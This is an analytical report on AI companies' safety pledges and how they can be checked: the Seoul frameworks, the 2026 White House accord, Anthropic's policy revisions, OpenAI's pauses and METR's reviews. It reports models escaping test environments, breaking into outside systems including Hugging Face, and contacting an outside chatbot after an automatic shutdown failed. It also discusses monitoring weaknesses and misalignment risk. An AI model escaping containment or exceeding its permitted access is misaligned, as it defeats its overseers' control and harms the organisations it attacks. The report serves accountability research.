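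The scores are even weaker evidence of whether signing changed anything, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed and no scores from before July 2023. They suspect the first signatories scored well because their business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

The commitments may have led to the Frontier Model Forum. Signatories promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards, and four of them founded the Forum that same month, though they may have planned it anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic also took a more substantial step by signing agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models for risk assessments.

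An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues describe, found a similar pattern. A year after the first seven companies signed, the magazine asked them what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems. The magazine also couldn't tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

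### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to test because they included a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. The company also had to promise not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

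Several organisations outside the United States signed the commitments. The first 16 signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, listed the frameworks that companies had published. By its count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by March 2025, and the count was still 12 in December 2025.

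| Safety framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published between the summit and March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Not on METR's list in December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

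The commitments probably explain why Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened, though they can't explain the three frameworks that already existed. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, in which case the deadline only made them do it sooner. Even so, this is better evidence that a pledge changed conduct than anything in the White House scores, because the three companies had never published such a document before and then did so by the deadline.

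xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. A company could therefore appear on time while leaving its current models outside the framework.

Eight companies appear to have missed the deadline, which carried no penalty. IBM and Samsung could argue that they weren't building the most capable models. That argument is weaker for Zhipu, MiniMax and Mistral, which compete more directly with the leading developers.

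Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework. A company that publishes one now may be doing so because of the law, so publication is weaker evidence than it used to be that the Seoul promise affects what companies do.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Signatories also promised at Seoul to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments. Google and its critics disagreed about whether the company kept that promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

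Google released the model, which it called its most intelligent yet, on 25 March 2025. Within days anyone could use it for free. But Google did not publish a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, until about three weeks after the release. Critics complained that the card had too little detail to show what testing the company had done, and Google published a longer report at the end of April.

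In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. It had labelled the first release "experimental" and argued that a full report could wait until the model was generally available.

The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because people need safety information when they start using a model and face the same risks whatever the company calls the release. But Google had a defence on the wording, because the Seoul commitments set no date for publishing test results and allowed companies to withhold information that was commercially sensitive or would increase risk. A rule requiring companies to publish a report on the day the public can first use a model would have settled the dispute.

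The 2023 White House commitments called for reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations and limitations, but they also did not specify how many days companies had to publish them.

### The White House accord of 2026

The next big pledge came after AI models repeatedly broke into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed such systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

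On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

The text is about a page long, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks each company to establish:

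1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
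4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later, but creates no legal duties now.

Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He defended letting the companies police themselves, saying that AI models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord.

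The signatories disagreed with some of Trump's advisers about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a beginning. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research centre on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

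The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way, by giving particular people inside each company the job of finding failures and having them fixed. A company has less excuse for ignoring a warning if a board committee received it in writing.

But the accord's four layers include no limit on risk, whereas the Seoul commitments at least required each company to decide what level of risk would stop a release. Under the accord, an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models carefully while the company keeps releasing models that many people would consider too dangerous. Responsible Care had a similar problem, because its certifiers checked companies' management rather than their pollution.

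### What has happened since

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would head it. This gave the accord a group of officials whose job was to follow up, which the 2023 commitments never had.

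The task force acted within days. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". One of the leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report security breaches and other problems to the government early.

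The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) adds that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, one of which concerns controlling models and holding someone accountable for them. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord.

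The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on several, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. (The White House listed SpaceX as one of the six, whereas earlier reports named xAI. Elon Musk runs both.) By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

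With these dates, outsiders could check whether companies have kept parts of the accord. In January, for example, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline without letting its auditor examine any models.

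Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards. Because each company writes its own standards, this order gives it an opportunity to choose ones it already meets. A more favourable reading is that an auditor hired early can help the company write better standards, though the auditor would later be judging the company against rules it had helped to write.

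Each company will also choose its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the trial there, so the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) calls the accord's approach to auditing a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and could profit from stricter requirements, but the concern is reasonable. The task force could address it by approving the auditors itself, or by having a second team repeat some of the auditors' tests.

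Ignoring the accord is risky even though it states no penalty, because the six companies want contracts, permits and goodwill from the administration that punished Anthropic. But the administration punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, and it has not yet punished a company for having too few. Companies may reasonably conclude that officials care more about access to powerful AI than about the quality of an audit.

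Companies continue to sign new pledges. In the week that the task force set its dates, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that agreed to ten principles for responsible AI. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

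## What happened to AI safety promises when they became costly?

AI companies have built safeguards that their own safety frameworks required and accepted delays of several weeks. They have been much less willing to promise a halt that could lose them their place among the leading developers. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, before it reached the levels at which stopping would have set it back the most.

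### How a safety framework works

Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as a set of "if-then" commitments. For biological weapons, such a framework has four steps:

1. The company tests whether a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a weapon.
2. It compares the results with a threshold that it set in advance.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards ready, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model.
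4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops training or releasing the model until they are.

The fourth step is a commitment to pause. The other steps take staff time and computing power, but a long pause could let rivals overtake the company. Without it, a company could discover that a model was dangerous, publish the finding and carry on.

A company can also weaken the earlier steps by moving a threshold or asking less of a safeguard.

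### Anthropic's promise and its revisions

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that under the policy the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

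The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, so the promise to halt was least precise for the most dangerous models. The company hoped to define the higher levels once it knew more.

The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still the current version when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

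| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to halt if safeguards weren't adequate |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tested models every six months instead of three; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
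| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer required level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to halt with plans, reports and conditional promises |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the trust that helps oversee Anthropic approve outside reviewers and request reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
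| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the research threshold; let the company show complete risk reports to 200 or more employees instead of nearly all staff |

Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as version 3.2, which gave the trust new powers. But several removed a duty shortly before or after it became inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then doubled the interval between rounds, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though it thought the resulting risk was low.

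These lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. The explanation for the longer interval is plausible. But a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by setting a later one, which a supplier to Nike or Gap could not do.

### Stronger safeguards in May 2025

The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic says that, to comply, it developed increasingly accurate filters for users' questions and the model's answers. It was unsure whether its models had passed a threshold in cases like this, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

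Anthropic might have built filters against biological weapons without a policy, and some other companies have introduced similar filters. But the policy gave Anthropic's staff a specific standard to meet before a launch. Many of the responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had lacked that kind of authority.

Anthropic gave up staff time and computing power, and later called the burden on its operations "reasonable". It had also made the standard slightly easier to meet that same month by excluding sophisticated insiders from the security requirement. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but a change so close to the deadline makes it harder to tell whether the company met the standard by improving its safeguards or by relaxing the requirement.

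### What replaced the promise to halt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For the most capable models, they call for security that could withstand even well-resourced attackers and a strong argument that the models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

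Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but the company grades its progress in public. One goal was to develop an internal method by January 2027 that worked at least as well as paying outsiders to find ways around its weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. So a company can meet a goal that isn't binding, though Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether it had met it.

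The company retained some promises to delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
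| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A less careful rival is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover, but it has given up most of its obligation to pause.

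### Anthropic's reasons

One of the three practical reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

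Second, governments had done less than Anthropic expected. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act, but politicians had turned their attention to competition and economic growth.

Third, some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company said it could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

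### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company stops developing AI while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5.9%. If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, that chance falls to about 4.0%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises each remaining company's risk from 2% to more than about 3%.

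The argument is stronger if the company that stops is unusually careful. If its risk is only 1%, the total starts at 4.9%, and the benefit of the pause disappears if each rival's risk rises from 2% to about 2.5%. This could happen if rivals took over its customers and spent the revenue on faster development, or if they had to do without safety techniques it would have invented.

A pause by Anthropic could make rivals more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic's good practices spread because job candidates and customers tell other companies about them, and that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead. If competitors copy these practices, some might also copy a pause. A pause by a leading company could also give governments the evidence of danger that Anthropic says they lacked. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared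 had "not yet arisen", so it had no direct evidence of how rivals would respond.

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promise. The company could reply that it had always called the policy a living document and that it announced the change before any halt was due. The earlier promise also had an exception, because a footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk.

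The critics are right about the substance. A pause commitment matters only when a company has a strong reason not to stop, and competition is the most obvious one. Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that some rivals might not stop. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than ignoring it, but it left anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it, in much the same position.

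### How other frameworks depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. Their frameworks, and Meta's, also came to depend on what competitors do.

| Company and year | Promise to hold back | Effect of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Not to release a model at its "High" level, or develop one at "Critical", without sufficient safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if a rival has a similar model without comparable ones |
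| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not to release a model at a critical level until it judges the safeguards adequate | Its use of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, 2025 | Not to release a model at its "high" level, and to stop developing one at "critical" if it can't reduce the risk | A model counts only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, the company has to confirm that the rival's model exists, announce the change, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards also have to remain more protective than the rival's, though that may not require much if the rival is very careless.

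Meta's version instead builds the comparison with rivals into the threshold. If a rival has already released a model that could help someone make a particular weapon, an equally capable Meta model may not "uniquely" enable someone to make it. Meta could then release its model without breaking or revising its framework.

Each of these clauses is reasonable if the company using it is right about its competitors. Together they could leave no company with a duty to stop, because each can point to another that hasn't stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty for breaking the code made compliance worthwhile, but these clauses weaken the incentive to comply by releasing a company from its promise when a rival behaves badly.

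The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 found that companies had weakened their pause pledges. Seven reviewers graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators. Grades in this index are normally low, and the best in the December 2025 edition was a C+.

The institute campaigns as well as assessing companies. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. It therefore has a reason to mark companies down for abandoning pause pledges, and people who think it is harmful for one company to pause alone would grade them differently. But readers can check the finding about Anthropic themselves by comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0 of the company's policy.

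### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

The loss of the old promise began to matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

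Anthropic had by then rewritten this threshold several times. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. For example, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in the computing power and efficiency behind AI, doubling the rate would bring roughly an 81-fold increase in a year, the same as two normal years. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors offset this, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged.

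A company can defend each of these changes as a clarification, and Anthropic admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". But unclear thresholds also let companies delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

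Under version 2.2, the research thresholds required safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without them. Under version 3.4, when Anthropic reaches the threshold, it takes on ambitious security projects, closely monitors its own AI development and, if it heavily redacts its risk report, gets an outside review. Whether it must also delay depends on its own judgement of how close and how careful its rivals are.

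### Restraint that the policy did not require

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

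A six-week delay matters when competitors are only a few months behind. Anthropic limited the lost time by continuing its smaller research projects, which Amodei said would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Investors don't seem to have minded. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and they may also have affected the price.

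Amodei said the delay was proactive and not a response to a security incident. He did not present it as required by the policy. The delay therefore shows what Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up in November, but not what they would have to give up if they changed their minds.

The company also began a small experiment in slowing down. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that the company would accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to do the same.

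Critics of Anthropic did not think a six-week delay made up for helping to set the industry's pace. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. More than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

In an earlier case of restraint, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave up sales to other customers, although the limited release also brought it publicity and the attention of government officials. Anthropic's safety framework probably didn't cause the decision, because none of the framework's capability thresholds at the time covered cyberattacks.

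### OpenAI stops some of its training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a more direct effect in August 2026. It requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", even if the company never plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

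On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and slowed Astra's development until safeguards were ready, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

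A larger pause followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) linked the pause to Astra and to a separate incident in July. During a test, other OpenAI models had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that the whole field needed shared standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

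For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

Astra is the best evidence that a framework's wording can affect training. OpenAI had written in advance that a "Critical" model needs protection during development, and it acted before it was certain that Astra had reached that level. It is less clear that the framework caused the wider pause, because OpenAI's models had already attacked another company and it would have been under pressure to act even without a framework.

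The pause came when OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's had exceeded $11.5 billion, according to Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Altman still expected to release a new model soon, so the delay mainly affected later ones.

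Liu also reported the suspicion that a laboratory could cite safety as the reason for stopping a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell which was the real reason. The Hugging Face attack and the Astra results make a failing run a less likely explanation for this pause, but future pauses may not have such well-documented causes.

The August safeguards soon proved insufficient. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, inside the company's 30-minute target, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, testing and the use of tools for its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped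 containment* (2026). It also decided to abandon that model's training run and start a new one.

Throwing away a training run is a larger sacrifice than delaying one. But OpenAI alone decided in August which work was safe to continue and would decide when to start again in September.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort over four years. This was the company's most precise early promise, and it looked like one outsiders could check because it gave a percentage and a time frame.

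OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already left. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

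The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would have owed the team 20 units, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If the company was using 300 units a year by 2024, the team's 5 units would be less than 2% of the total.

If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI gave up very little and kept scarce chips for products and other research. The company had not published how much computing power it had secured or how much the team used, so outsiders had to rely on former employees for this information. The 33/50 programme on chemical releases also set numerical targets, but the law required factories to report the figures needed to check them.

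## Who can check what AI companies say?

Outsiders can check most AI safety promises only if the company lets them. Some companies now do, but they still decide who gets access and, to a large extent, which evidence the public sees.

Suppose a company promises to release its next model only with working safeguards against biological weapons. An outsider would need to know five things to check that promise.

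| What an outsider needs to know | Who can see it today | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests the company ran | Staff, and evaluators with deep access | The tests the company chooses to describe |
| What the results were | The same people, and governments that run their own tests | Summaries, often with redactions |
| Which safeguards are working | Staff and some evaluators | A description, and the chance to probe released models |
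| Which unreleased models staff are using | Staff and some evaluators | Very little |
| What has gone wrong | The company, and sometimes the victim | Whatever either of them discloses |

The possible checkers differ in how much they can see and how free they are to talk about it.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The company | The company | Everything | The company |
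| Nonprofit evaluator at Anthropic | Anthropic | The evaluator, with free use of Anthropic's models | Internal tools and data | The evaluator, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Commercial tester or auditor | The company | Usually the company | What the contract allows | Usually the company |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Models that companies submit | The government |
| Whistleblower | Nobody | Nobody | Whatever the job reveals | The whistleblower, at some personal risk |
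| Independent researcher | The researcher | Universities and other funders | Released models and public documents | The researcher |

### What companies publish

Developers seldom publish the results of outside tests. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They found no information about outside testing for 23, and no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25. Some developers may have commissioned tests and kept the results private, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

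Anthropic publishes much more, including a 186-page risk report in August 2026, but the private version of that report sometimes gave a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' accounts of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

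The public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to a factor of two. That matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed.

A company also can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings. The company had not known about the gap when it previously rated that risk, so the rating was too favourable.

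### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also concluded in August that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. It had previously called this risk "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the conclusion with several claims, including these:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly.
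2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed.
4. If they do have it, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

On 20 October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

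The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a reassuring result from those methods is weak evidence that the risk is low.

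The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would therefore have trusted one of the main safeguards too much, and they still can't see the examples to judge how serious the weakness is.

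METR's agreement with Anthropic may not last, because it depends on the models being unable to do great harm. If the models keep getting more capable, Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards and the models' goals.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines (METR, 2026). An outside reviewer can therefore influence what a company tells the public, even if the reviewer has no power over what the company builds.

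### Evaluators inside the company

METR's reviewers have since gained much more access. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Six METR employees now have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto, though Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

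METR used this kind of access to study how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. From August to October, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free.

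The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators had the right to disclose this, and they listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss. METR's October review had no redactions even though Anthropic could have vetoed it, probably because the reviewers had seen less that the company wanted to hide. The extra access gave the public a better-informed opinion, but much of the evidence behind it remained secret.

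Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be a check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

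METR criticized two consecutive risk reports, which suggests that these ties haven't kept it quiet. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can stop inviting METR after a bad report, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Even an evaluator that charges nothing may want to keep its access, just as the auditors in Gujarat wanted to keep their clients.

Anthropic has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or be relatives, partners or housemates of its employees. The rules don't mention friendship. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic must approve the choice. Reviewers may criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

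Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own policy. The review will examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The main limitation of Responsible Care's certification was that it, too, checked procedures rather than outcomes.

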